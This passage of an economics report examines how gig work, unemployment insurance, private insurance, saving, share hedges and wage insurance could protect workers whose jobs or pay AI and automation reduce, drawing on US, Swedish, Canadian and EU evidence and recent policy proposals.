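If *O* is $6,000, the firm hires by the task only if *T* is below $3,430. If *T* is $10,000, the firm employs her. If *T* is $2,000, it hires by the task and saves $1,430 a year, and she is no worse off.

The worker does worse if so many people want the work that nobody can insist on the extra $2,570 in average pay. The firm then switches as soon as *T* drops below $6,000, and she bears the risk without extra pay. Social contributions also raise the threshold. If the firm owes $3,000 a year for an employee and nothing for a freelancer, the original threshold rises from $3,430 to $6,430. The firm may then contract out work that would be cheaper to keep in-house if both arrangements carried the same charge.

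AI could also lower *O*, for instance by planning shifts and checking work inside the firm, and then the boundary might not move. *T* may also fall less than the argument assumes. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic help with job applications raises an applicant's chance of being hired, but they also warn that applications can overwhelm employers when they take little effort to send. A business that receives 2,000 polished proposals for one small task may prefer someone it already knows. For freelancers, an AI agent that lines up the next job would shorten idle time.

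The American tax records show little net shift to contract work up to 2023. Platform and other contract work together made up 11.2 per cent of the workforce in 2018, including an estimate for drivers missing from the forms, and 11.3 per cent in 2023. Outside the platforms, the number of contractors fell by about 11 per cent between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and was still about as low in 2023. But these records stop a year after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had agents that could do any hiring. The newer payroll data show young people getting fewer of the exposed jobs, but not whether software, a freelancer or nobody now does the work.

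Freelancers are probably more exposed to AI than employees who do the same tasks. An employer has some reason to consider what a worker would lose if dismissed, but a client who buys one translation just compares prices. If software does $44,000 worth of translation for $20,000, a freelancer who offers nothing better has to match that price or lose the work. She may still gain if the software lets her take on more jobs or harder ones.

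AI also creates task work. Developers hire lawyers, doctors and programmers by the task to write difficult questions and grade a model's answers. These professionals carry every risk in the table. Their work also helps train the models, and developers may need less of it as the models improve, so even well-paid work of this kind may not last.

### Gig work as insurance

The opposing view is that gig work itself provides insurance, because people can turn to it when other income falls. Paul Oyer, an economist at Stanford, told the Los Angeles news outlet LAist that the ease of starting gig work was unprecedented. A restaurant worker who needs money quickly because her shifts were cut can drive for Uber without an interview or a fixed schedule.

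In *Essays on Consumption and Labor Supply*, Koustas (2018) studied ride-hailing drivers through a personal finance app that recorded their income, spending and savings. Before they began driving, their spending rose and fell with the pay from their main job. After they started, this link was 82 per cent weaker. For example, a $100 drop in pay that would previously have cut someone's spending by $50 would now cut it by $9. According to LAist, driving replaced an average of 73 per cent of the income lost from the main job.

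Koustas estimates that a flexible second job is worth more than $1,800 a year to these drivers. His results also suggest that they value the free time they give up fairly little, so they lose little by insuring themselves this way. People who value their evenings more, or who already work long hours, would gain less.

The bank records also show that in months when people earned money on labour platforms, their other income was 14 per cent lower, and the platform earnings made up almost exactly the difference. Many of these people seem to have been in financial trouble already, rather than having cut their other work in order to drive. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Bridging the Gap* (2019) finds that both pay and bank balances fell by almost 10 per cent in the ten weeks before a family's first platform income. Koustas saw a similar decline but notes that some people may have run down their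 savings on purpose while preparing to start.

*Gig-Labor* (Fos, Hamdi, Kalda and Nickerson, 2025) addresses this problem by comparing people whose access to Uber differed for reasons outside their control. Uber reached different cities at different times and accepted only cars less than 15 years old. After a layoff, the owner of a 14-year-old car could therefore drive for Uber, while a similar person with a 16-year-old car could not.

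The Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* summarises a study covering about a quarter of all American job separations from 2011 to 2017. Laid-off workers with access to Uber had about $689 less debt than similar workers without it. They were about 3.3 per cent less likely to collect unemployment benefits, and their rate of missed payments was about 4.9 per cent lower. The effects were strongest in states with low benefits, as one would expect if people drove because the benefits did not cover their bills.

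The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. Fos and colleagues could not see who drove, so the $689 is an average that includes people who never did. In the Institute's data for 2016 and 2017, the share of families with income from transport platforms rose from 0.43 to 0.74 per cent around a job loss. If only 0.31 per cent of laid-off workers had started driving, each driver's debt would have to be about $222,000 lower to produce that average. The Institute counts only families that received unemployment benefits, so it misses people who drove instead of claiming. But even if ten times as many drove, the figure would be about $22,000 each. Nickerson himself says that the study cannot properly measure the size of the effect.

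The few families that turned to platforms received an extra $150 to $250 a week, before the cost of fuel and wear on the car. Men were more likely than women to use platforms in this way.

In Kisan Choi's model, easy but low-paid gig work reduces unemployment. The gains are largest for people who cannot claim unemployment insurance, and generous benefits discourage people from taking gigs. Gig work and public insurance can therefore crowd each other out. When the United States extended benefits to platform workers during the pandemic, the effect on gig work was small. Garin and colleagues estimate that the benefits led about 26,000 people to leave gig work, compared with more than 2 million who entered it in 2020 alone.

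### Where the fallback fails

A gig driver has to work for the money and supply the car, unlike someone who draws on an insurance fund. Gig work can therefore replace income lost to a layoff or a quiet month, but not income lost to an injury that prevents driving, such as a broken leg.

Gig driving may also delay a return to better work, because it takes time that could go to looking for a job or learning a skill. Suppose driving brings in $200 a week for half a year, or $5,200, but leads someone to settle for a job that pays $2,000 a year less. After three years she has lost $6,000, more than she earned from driving. Jackson uses American tax data to study this trade-off between smoother income during unemployment and later skills and earnings. Fos and colleagues found that access to Uber also helped people who returned to regular employment within a year, so for many it seems to have been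 temporary work between regular jobs.

Flexibility also does not seem to give self-employed people all the protection they want. Boeri and colleagues surveyed workers in Britain, Italy and the United States in 2017 and 2018. Self-employed people without staff often wanted more hours, and they had less access to cash and were more vulnerable to shocks than self-employed people with staff. They said they would pay more than the contribution rate for ordinary employees to get some social insurance. They did not have to pay anything when they said this, and the people most likely to need the insurance may have been the keenest. Boeri and colleagues also explain that such demand can go unmet because insurers cannot easily tell whether a self-employed person has lost work or has chosen to do less.

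In the same surveys, about as many gig workers wanted more hours as were happy with the hours they had. Ipsos (2026), a polling company apparently working for Uber, emphasises research that found many people who choose flexible work put a monetary value on controlling their working time. It cites a 2017 study by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, which Boeri and colleagues cite for the opposite point. That study found that most applicants for call-centre jobs did not value flexibility and strongly disliked irregular hours set at short notice. The two readings are compatible because some people will accept lower pay to choose their own hours, and hardly anyone wants an employer to change their hours without warning.

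Gig work is least reliable when many people need it at once. Suppose layoffs increase the number of drivers by half while customers take the same number of trips. A driver who was busy for 60 per cent of her hours is now busy for 40 per cent, and her weekly income falls from $576 to $384. The newcomers have recovered part of their lost income at the expense of people who were already driving.

The pandemic was different because it also created new work. Another 3.1 million people entered platform work in 2021, and more of them came from industries and age groups where many people had claimed unemployment benefits. Ride-hailing could not have absorbed them, since the number of drivers in Chicago fell by about 60 per cent in 2020 and was still about 20 per cent below its 2019 level in 2024. Delivery grew instead, because people who stayed at home ordered food and groceries.

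Automation might reduce the gig work available to people who lose their jobs. Before the pandemic, about 90 per cent of platform workers did transport work, and driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities. If these vehicles take over most trips, the same advances in AI could eliminate both an accounts clerk's job and the driving work she would otherwise fall back on. Gig work would then be much weaker insurance against automation than against a single firm's bad year.

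### Restoring employee status

One response is to treat more platform workers as employees. Its defenders argue that many of them are effectively employees already. They say a company that sets the price, takes a commission and can close the account has much of an employer's power, and should carry an employer's risks too. The Economic Policy Institute makes this case for Uber drivers. Boeri and colleagues add that workers often have little choice, because some firms offer only self-employment for what is really a dependent job. Two out of three Italian gig workers in their survey did not know their contractual status. Boeri and colleagues recommend enforcing the minimum wage in such work and reconsidering the tax advantages that make self-employment attractive.

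Critics of guaranteed hourly pay worry that it would limit the open entry that makes platforms useful in an emergency. A driver who earns $24 per busy hour and is busy 60 per cent of the time makes $14.40 per hour logged in. If the law guaranteed her $18 per logged-in hour, the platform would need to keep its drivers busy 75 per cent of the time to break even, assuming unchanged fares and commissions. It could then serve the same customers with a fifth fewer driver hours. Drivers who kept their place would earn more and wait less, but the platform would turn others away, perhaps including someone who wanted to drive for six weeks between jobs. Higher fares would let it keep more drivers, but some customers would take fewer trips.

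The JPMorgan Chase Institute suggests considering people who depend on platforms for a living separately from those who use them as a stopgap. Employee status suits the first group better. It would not by itself give them steady hours, as hourly workers' experience shows, but it can bring sick pay, unemployment cover and payment for waiting time. Another option is to provide benefits that do not depend on employee status.

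The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves the conditions largely to member states, as Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* explains. The directive also requires a human to take or review automated decisions with major consequences for working conditions, which should offer some protection against losing access to a platform without explanation.

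Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft law would take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

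The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has taken a broader approach. On 12 June 2026 its members voted 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, to adopt Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that the convention applies to platform workers whatever their legal status. It covers social security, pay and the use of algorithms to manage people, and it applies to online freelancing and data work as well as driving and delivery.

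The ILO's gig economy convention could eventually benefit many people. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 and 435 million platform workers in 2023. But countries must first ratify the convention and put it into their own law, as Garcia (2026) notes in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*.

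## Unemployment insurance, private insurance and saving

Hardly any insurer sells a policy that pays out when work is scarce, either to gig drivers, who have no employer to steady their income, or to ordinary employees. Private insurance against income lost to illness is more common. According to *Choice in Insurance Markets* (Hendren, Landais and Spinnewijn, 2021), a third of American workers had private long-term disability cover in 2019. Private top-ups to unemployment benefits, provided through unions and employers, reached only 2 per cent of the workforce in 1997.

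### What workers know about their own jobs

At least two American companies have tried to sell insurance against job loss. PayCheck Guardian started in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants said it failed because customers knew their own situation better than the company did. IncomeAssure later sold top-ups to state unemployment benefits. *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) estimates that its prices were more than six times the expected payout.

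Hendren tested the consultants' explanation with a survey of Americans over 50 and their spouses. Employees estimated their chance of losing their jobs within a year, and later reported whether they had. About 3 per cent had. Those who gave higher estimates lost their jobs more often, even compared with people of the same age, pay, occupation and length of service, all of which an insurer could observe. Households also acted on what workers knew. The spouses of workers who gave higher estimates were more likely to start working, and in a second survey, households spent 2.7 per cent less on food one to two years before a job loss, while their income was still steady.

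Workers' private knowledge of their own risk of job loss can destroy the market for private unemployment insurance. Suppose 100 workers can buy a policy that pays $1,000 on job loss. Ninety have a 1 per cent chance of losing their jobs and ten have a 21 per cent chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. The average chance is 3 per cent, so the insurer must charge $30 to break even. Each of the ninety has an expected payout of $10 and might pay $16 for the policy, so they don't buy it. The price then has to rise to $210, the average expected payout to the remaining ten. If those ten also differ in risk, the safest of them leave next.

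For a worker whose own chance of job loss is *p*, the price that covers everyone at least as risky, divided by the worker's own expected payout, is roughly

*T*(*p*) = E[*P* | *P* ≥ *p*] / *p*,

where *P* is the chance of job loss across all workers and E stands for the average. For the ninety, *T* is 3. A private market needs at least some workers who will pay *T* times their expected payout. Hendren estimates that people would pay at most about 1.6 times, while *T* is at least 4.4. A more cautious method, which needs fewer assumptions, puts the average *T* at 1.8 or more.

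The usual remedies do little. With a six-month wait before any claim, the cautious estimate is still about 1.6. Selling only to people with five years' service makes the problem worse. Fewer than 2 per cent of them lose their jobs in a year, so the few who expect to lose theirs raise the price considerably. Public benefits probably don't explain the missing market either. Hendren calculates that without them people might pay a markup three times as large, for a total of 2.8 times the expected payout, which is still too little.

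The survey leaves out the self-employed and most young workers. The calculation also assumes that people judge their risk correctly on average and that everyone at higher risk buys insurance. If many cautious people in safe jobs bought it too, the price could be lower.

Moral hazard alone cannot explain the missing market for private unemployment insurance. A policy that paid $10 on job loss would hardly change anyone's behaviour, so if moral hazard were the only problem, insurers could sell at least a little cover. But moral hazard does limit how much cover is worth selling, and the premiums on small policies may not pay for the cost of running the business.

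### What happens when workers can choose

Sweden gives every worker a low basic benefit and lets them buy more. In the early 2000s the basic benefit was 320 kronor (about $35) per working day, less than a fifth of the median wage. For about 100 kronor a month, a worker could instead get 80 per cent of previous pay, up to a cap. Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance*, matched these choices to unemployment records for the whole Swedish workforce. Buyers were 2.3 times as likely to be unemployed as people who kept the basic benefit.

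Some of this gap arises because people who expect to become unemployed buy the cover (selection), and some because people with better benefits stay unemployed longer (moral hazard). To separate the two, Landais and colleagues predicted each worker's risk of unemployment from circumstances largely outside the worker's control. They attribute 25 to 30 per cent of the gap to selection and the rest to moral hazard. By that estimate, buyers would have been about 1.3 to 1.4 times as likely as non-buyers to be unemployed even on the basic benefit.

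The voluntary scheme survived because taxpayers paid for most of it. Premiums covered 31 per cent of the extra cost, and around 86 per cent of workers bought the cover. When a new government more than quadrupled the premium in 2007, only about a tenth of workers dropped out. The government then tied each fund's fee partly to unemployment among its members. Workers began to leave the riskier funds, and in 2014 the government went back to a single price.

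Landais and colleagues do not recommend making everyone buy the better cover. The people who turned it down valued it at less than it would have cost, largely because they too would have stayed unemployed longer if they had it. This argument assumes that they chose well, and Hendren and colleagues note that Swedes' choices are correlated with their IQ test scores. Denmark also has a voluntary scheme, and *Identifying Risk-based Selection in Social Insurance* (2022) finds that the people who join it are also worse risks.

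### When no employer can confirm the loss

An employer can tell an insurer that a job has ended and why, but nobody can do this for a freelancer, whose income may have fallen because they lost clients, turned work down or sent an invoice late. If a policy pays half of any monthly shortfall below $4,000, a translator who normally earns $4,000 a month can move a $2,000 invoice from March to April, collect $1,000 from the insurer and still receive the $2,000 from the client.

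Sweden lets self-employed people buy the better cover on the same terms as employees, but they have to close the business before they can claim. Closure is good evidence of a loss, but this rule means the insurance doesn't cover slow months or falling prices, which are the more common risks in freelance work. A freelancer who still has three clients would also have to give them up to claim.

Elsewhere in Europe, voluntary schemes have attracted few self-employed people. Austria opened its unemployment insurance to them in 2009, but very few joined. Their choice binds them for eight years, so that they cannot wait to join until just before they lose work. Germany lets people who leave a job to start a business stay insured, but far fewer did so after the government sharply raised the premium in 2011 and 2012. Self-employed people expressed interest in insurance in Boeri and colleagues' surveys,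 so perhaps few join these schemes because the terms suit them badly.

### The best level of benefits

A public scheme can make everyone join, which solves adverse selection but not moral hazard. Under the Baily–Chetty condition, the government should raise benefits until the markup workers would pay for one more dollar of cover equals the extra cost that the dollar creates by lengthening unemployment. Martin Baily, one of the founders of implicit contract theory, derived the condition in 1978, and Raj Chetty generalised it in 2006.

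Let *π* be the chance of being unemployed and *b* the benefit. A benefit that is one dollar higher costs *π* in direct payments. It also makes unemployment more common, which costs a further *b* *π*′(*b*). The total is *π*(1 + *ε*), where

*ε* = *b* *π*′(*b*) / *π*

is the percentage rise in unemployment when the benefit goes up by 1 per cent. If workers would pay a markup of *η* over the expected payout, the extra dollar is worth *π*(1 + *η*) to them. At the best benefit level the two are equal, so *η* = *ε*. The markup depends on how much more a dollar matters to someone out of work, which gives approximately

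*u*′(*c*ᵤ) / *u*′(*c*ₑ) − 1 = *ε*,

where *c*ᵤ is what a person consumes when unemployed and *c*ₑ when employed. If workers differ, the condition uses averages and becomes E[*πη*] = E[*πε*].

Hendren and colleagues report a median *ε* of 0.53 from 18 studies in five countries. For someone who draws $400 a week for 20 weeks, raising the benefit by 1%, or $4 a week, costs $80 directly. At the median *ε*, the person also stays unemployed 0.53% longer, or about 0.1 weeks, which costs another $42. Each extra dollar of cover therefore costs about $1.53.

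Economists disagree about whether an extra dollar of unemployment benefits is worth what it costs. The usual method estimates its value from how far spending falls after a job loss. Hendren puts the fall at 8 to 13 per cent, once he allows for people who cut back in advance. With a risk aversion of 2, the extra dollar is then worth $1.16 to $1.26, which implies that benefits are already too high. His own method is based on how much people cut spending while they still have a job. By that method, the dollar is worth about $1.60 and benefits are slightly too low. The cost is also uncertain, because it depends partly on how much benefits discourage work. Equitable Growth cites research on California between 2000 and 2020 which found that they did so very little.

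### How far employers withdraw

Generous public benefits make dismissal cheaper for firms, so employers may protect jobs less. Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi, in *Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms*, looked for this effect in company records from 41 countries between 1988 and 2013. They found it only in family firms, which offer the most job security. Pagano reports that family firms absorb nearly all of a fall in sales without cutting jobs where there are no unemployment benefits, but that this protection is about a third weaker where benefits replace half of lost wages.

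Balke and Lamadon measure the effect on pay as well as jobs, using a model fitted to Swedish records. They estimate that employers withdraw enough of their own insurance to undo 30 per cent of what the government provides through redistribution. In an earlier version of the paper, the figure was almost 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, a government has to provide $10,000 of protection to add $7,000 for employees.

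Workers get some of the difference back in pay. Family firms pay 2 to 7 per cent less than other firms, and Ellul and colleagues find that this pay gap is smaller where public benefits are more generous.

A scheme for people displaced by automation would probably crowd out less of the insurance that firms provide. In Ellul and colleagues' data, public insurance does not substitute for firms' insurance when the shock to the firm is lasting, as automation usually is. Family firms protect workers against such shocks no more than other firms do, so they have little extra protection to withdraw.

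Gig workers have no income insurance from an employer, but covering them publicly could shift more work from employees to freelancers. In the earlier example, a worker wanted an extra $2,570 a year to accept uncertain pay instead of a steady wage. If a public scheme removed half of that risk, she would ask for less, and hiring her by the task would become cheaper. Charging clients the same contribution for a freelancer as for an employee would reduce this effect. For employees, contributions that rise each time a firm dismisses someone make the firm pay more of the resulting cost. American states already use such contributions, but they often cap the increase, according to AI Frontiers.

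### Who American unemployment insurance leaves out

States fund unemployment benefits with payroll taxes on employers, so the self-employed are normally not covered. About 16.5 million people were self-employed in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Applicants must also have earned enough over a set period, generally 12 months, which rules out new graduates and many part-time workers.

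Those who do qualify may receive little. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and North Carolina stop at 12. Fortune reports that the original aim was to replace half of previous wages, and that many states now replace 30 per cent or less. If the 55-year-old on $50,000 spends six months out of work, she loses $25,000 in pay. Benefits at half her wage for 26 weeks would replace $12,500 of that, but benefits at 30 per cent for 12 weeks would replace only about $3,460, or 14 per cent.

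The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost three quarters of the unemployed people who might have been eligible for unemployment insurance had not applied. Some do not know that they qualify. In an experiment with 50,000 people who were probably unemployed, McQuillan and Moore (2026, *Barriers to Benefits*) found that informational letters increased both applications and payments, mostly among low-wage workers. Letters are cheap compared with a new programme, but they cannot help people whom the rules exclude.

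### Covering gig workers in the pandemic

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers and the self-employed. Equitable Growth reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 per cent. The share was 90 per cent in California and 25 per cent in Florida, where benefit periods were so short that many people used up their benefits.

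The programme showed that the United States could pay gig workers quickly on a large scale. It was less useful as a test of insurance. The federal budget funded it and recipients had paid no premiums, so it gives no evidence on whether drivers would join a scheme they had to pay for. Verification was also poor. Applicants at first certified their own loss of work, fraud was widespread, and Congress began to require documents at the end of 2020.

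The benefits led people to work less. Economists who compared areas on either side of state borders found that each extra dollar of benefits reduced self-employed people's earnings by 30 cents and platform workers' by 48 cents. A driver who received $400 a week would have earned about $190 less and ended up about $210 better off. Garin and colleagues' estimate that only 26,000 people left gig work because of the benefits can still be right, because a driver can cut hours without quitting.

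A response of 48 cents is large, as expected among people who choose their own hours. But in 2020 the payments were partly meant to help people stay at home, and the same research found that mortality among older gig workers fell by 0.36 percentage points. The lost work would have no such benefit in an ordinary slump, though drivers might also cut their hours less if working did not put them at risk of infection.

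### Current proposals

On 23 October 2026, Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden presented the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set national minimum standards for benefits, bring more kinds of workers into the regular system, and create a jobseeker's allowance for those still left out, such as gig workers. Workers displaced by technology could receive "Transition Wages", up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. The Democrats lack a Senate majority, so the bill needs Republican votes.

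Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, but reaching that threshold from the current 4.0 per cent would require more than 7 million additional people to be unemployed. AI could stop hiring in several occupations without raising unemployment close to that level. The jobseeker's allowance seems better suited to what the payroll records show so far, because it would reach young people who have not been hired, whereas Transition Wages require a person to have lost a job.

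Insurance that covers only job losses caused by technology requires some proof of the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that eligibility would be hard to define in a separate programme for AI, and that Congress might fail to renew it. The Argument objects to such a programme because nobody yet knows which jobs AI will eliminate. AI Frontiers prefers a separate, compulsory scheme. Contractors would contribute through their quarterly tax payments, and companies that use a lot of AI would pay more. Making the scheme compulsory would deal with adverse selection, but administrators would still have to decide whose jobs AI had taken.

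*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that workers choose between the state's insurance fund and one run by a certified union or other worker organisation, which would pay benefits, find jobs for workers and arrange training. Employers and workers would contribute, the federal government would add a subsidy, and contributions would follow workers from job to job. Hertel-Fernandez also hopes the funds would help unions recruit, as similar funds have in Scandinavia.

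The Swedish experience suggests that if the state paid each fund the same amount per member, a fund for claims clerks would run short while one for nurses built up a surplus. Hertel-Fernandez would have the state transfer enough to cover each fund's benefits. That avoids the problem but leaves a fund with little financial reason to get its members back to work. Unions may be good at this anyway, since they know the trade and can tell when a member is not really looking for work.

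### Saving

Saving avoids the problems insurers face. Savers have no reason to exaggerate a loss, because they would be taking their own money, and they can use their savings for a slow month or a lost job. The driver whose weekly income falls from $576 to $432 loses $576 over four weeks, so savings equal to one good week's income would cover the loss.

A lasting loss is far harder to save for. The 55-year-old whose pay falls permanently by 15 per cent loses about $64,000. To save that much, she would have had to put aside a tenth of her $50,000 salary every year for eleven years at 3 per cent interest. She would have gone without that $5,000 a year even if she never lost her job, though she would then keep the savings. If one worker in fifty suffered such a loss each year, a common fund could cover everyone from the first day for about $1,280 a year each, plus running costs.

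### Livelihood insurance

In *The New Financial Order* (2003), the economist Robert Shiller proposed livelihood insurance, which would pay according to an index of incomes in an occupation, regardless of the policyholder's own losses. If bookkeepers' incomes fell far enough, every insured bookkeeper would receive money, including those who were doing well.

If the payout depended on an index for the whole occupation, a bookkeeper could not raise it by working less or delaying an invoice, and knowing that her own boss planned to dismiss her would give her no advantage over the insurer. But someone who lost a job in a thriving occupation would get nothing. In Autor and Thompson's comparison, accounting clerks became better paid as their numbers shrank. A policy tied to their average wage would have paid nothing to the clerks who had to leave, so the index would need to keep tracking workers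 after they leave the occupation.

Insurers have not taken up the idea on a large scale. One difficulty is that an insurer would owe money to everyone in an occupation at once, so it would need investors willing to take on that risk.

### Owning shares in AI companies

A worker could also try to hedge by holding an asset that gains value when her wages fall. If AI companies profit by replacing clerks, a clerk who owns shares in those companies might recover her lost pay through dividends and higher share prices.

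The hedge requires a large investment. Suppose the shares would double if AI cut the 55-year-old's pay by 15 per cent. She would need $64,000 of them to make up her loss, or $128,000 if they would rise by only half. Her house and savings together are worth $200,000. A 25-year-old has more future pay to protect and hardly any money to invest, so the hedge is least available to the people employers have stopped hiring.

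Buying shares in AI companies insures a worker against automation only if AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expect. Share prices already include the profits investors foresee, so a clerk who buys now earns no extra return if AI replaces her when investors expected it to. The company whose shares she owns may also miss out on the profits, because a rival may build a better model or competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

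Shares can also fall just when a worker needs them. Share prices usually drop when investors become warier of risk, and Meeuwis and colleagues found that firms insure their workers least at those times. If a boom in AI shares ended in a financial crisis, the clerk could lose her job and much of her hedge in the same year.

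## Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds a job, even if the new job pays much less than the old one. Wage insurance then pays a share of the gap between old and new pay, up to a cap and for a fixed time.

### How the payment works

Suppose a worker's pay falls from $60,000 a year to $42,000. The gap is $18,000, so a scheme that covers half of it pays her $9,000 a year and brings her income up to $51,000. If *w*₀ is her old pay, *w* her new pay and *φ* the share of the gap that the scheme covers, her income is

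*w* + *φ*(*w*₀ − *w*)

whenever *w* is below *w*₀.

Real schemes can be much less generous. The United States offered wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that it covered up to half of lost pay for up to two years, but paid at most $10,000 in total and only to people whose new job paid no more than $50,000. The worker in the example would receive $9,000 in the first year and $1,000 in the second, which is 28 per cent of the $36,000 she loses over those two years. A programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $60,000 would lose far more but receive nothing, because the new salary is above the $50,000 limit.

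The time limit matters most when the loss is permanent. If the 55-year-old on $50,000 finds a job that pays 15 per cent less, the American scheme would give her $3,750 a year for two years. The total of $7,500 is about a ninth of the $64,000 she stands to lose before she retires.

Wage insurance differs from several similar payments. The old employer pays severance, and the amount does not depend on what the worker earns next. A re-employment bonus is a fixed sum for finding work quickly. Wage subsidies go to people because their pay is low, or to firms that hire them. Suppose two people with similar families earn $30,000, but only one used to earn more. The Earned Income Tax Credit, the largest American wage subsidy, treats them alike, while wage insurance would pay only the one whose earnings fell. Wandner (2016), in *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States*, adds that "insurance"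 strictly means a scheme funded by premiums from workers or employers, whereas most proposals would use general taxes.

Wage insurance gives workers a reason to accept lower pay and to search harder, because it makes lower-paid jobs worth more to them. Suppose the worker who used to earn $60,000 would normally refuse any job below $48,000. If the insurance covers half the gap between her old and new pay, a job at $36,000 also gives her $48,000 while the payments last. She now has a reason to accept less than $48,000, but she would probably hold out for somewhat more than $36,000, because the payments end and because they would also top up other offers she might wait for.

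It is less clear that she would end up on lower pay. People who stay out of work longer tend to get worse job offers, so someone who returns sooner may avoid part of that decline.

### Workers on either side of 50

The American scheme began as a pilot in 2002 and became permanent in 2009. Only people aged 50 or over could claim. More than 30,000 did so between 2009 and 2021, and they received about $5,600 on average.

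Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit to estimate the scheme's effects. Workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 were much like colleagues who lost theirs at 49, but only the older workers could claim wage insurance straight away. Both groups could get retraining, with up to three years of unemployment benefits while they trained. The researchers linked the programme's records of affected workplaces to Census earnings data for 25 jurisdictions, and followed workers for up to four years after they lost their jobs.

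Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To allow for this, the researchers looked at workers whose workplaces had applied to the trade programme and been turned down. These workers could not claim wage insurance at any age, so a change at 50 should reflect disability benefits alone. The two groups contained 76,500 people in total.

Two years after the job loss, being just over 50 raised the employment rate by 8.8 percentage points in the approved group and lowered it by 7.7 points in the rejected group. Hyman and colleagues treat the difference between these changes as the effect of wage insurance. Measured this way, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 points in the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. The table gives their other main results, with quarters converted to months.

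| Outcome over four years | Workers just under 50 | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, not counting the payments | $68,630 | $18,260 more |
| First spell without work | 17.8 months | 3.0 months shorter |
| All time without work | 21.5 months | 3.8 months shorter |
| Share who found any job | 80 per cent | No clear change |
| Earnings in the first full quarter back at work | $7,929 | No clear change |

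About two thirds of the extra earnings came from more time employed. That is plausible, since 3.8 more months at the pay these workers typically received would add between $10,000 and $12,500. The remaining third, about $6,300, came from higher pay among people with jobs, mostly in the fourth year, and is harder to explain. Eligible workers did not go to larger or older firms. They were also no more likely to move to another county or change industry, although supporters of wage insurance had hoped it would help people leave declining industries.

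The scheme more than paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues put its cost at about $3,120 per eligible worker, nearly all of it in payments to workers, while the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker. A little over half of the gain came from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on the extra earnings. The calculation excludes the further benefit of a steadier income to cautious people.

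A scheme for ordinary displaced workers would probably save less. Their benefits usually run out after 26 weeks, so getting someone back to work after that saves nothing on benefits. But the taxes alone, at roughly $5,000 per worker, would still cover the cost.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Nearly half of the employment effect at two years comes from the fall in the rejected group, and that part depends on the assumption that approved workers would have seen the same fall without wage insurance. At age 55, disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had at 50 in the rejected group, which supports the assumption. NBER's research summary *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) shows that without the rejected group the gain in earnings would be about $10,000.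 The researchers calculate that the scheme would pay for itself even then.

They also built a model of how people search for work. It predicts that wage insurance shortens the first spell without work by about a month and a half, half the three-month reduction estimated from the data. The margin of error around that estimate runs from about three weeks to five months, which includes the model's figure.

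### Weaker results in Virginia, Canada and Germany

An earlier study by the same researchers and Theodore Naff, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found less benefit. It followed 2,030 people in Virginia who had lost their jobs because of trade, and compared those aged 50 to 54 with those aged 45 to 49. About 30 per cent of the older group received wage insurance. The older group was more likely to have a job in the first three years, but not afterwards, and its later earnings relative to old pay were equal or slightly lower.

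The two studies agree that the gain in employment fades, but disagree about pay in the fourth year. In their later paper, the researchers say that comparing such wide age groups understates the effect, because people who lose a job in their early fifties do worse than those in their late forties even when benefits are the same. They had also pointed out that most of the younger Virginians took retraining, which raises later earnings, so similar results for the two groups need not mean that wage insurance does nothing. But retraining cannot explain why the studies differ, because the younger workers in the national study had the same option. The $6,300 from higher pay is therefore the least secure part of the national estimate.

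Canada tested wage insurance with a randomised experiment, the Earnings Supplement Project, which Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) evaluated. In 1995 and 1996 the researchers enrolled 8,144 displaced workers in five cities and offered a random half of them 75 per cent of the gap between their old and new pay, up to C$250 a week. To qualify, a worker had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and payments ended two years after the offer.

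*Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010) reports that the offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by only 4.4 percentage points. After 15 months, people who had received the offer earned 4.6 per cent less on average than those who had not, which suggests that some had taken worse jobs. Time on unemployment benefits hardly changed.

In the first 15 months, the offer cost the government $1,340 per person but left the average person only $569 better off. Most of the difference replaced wages that people would have earned without the offer. A few people gained much more than the average, since the two in ten who received payments got $8,705 each.

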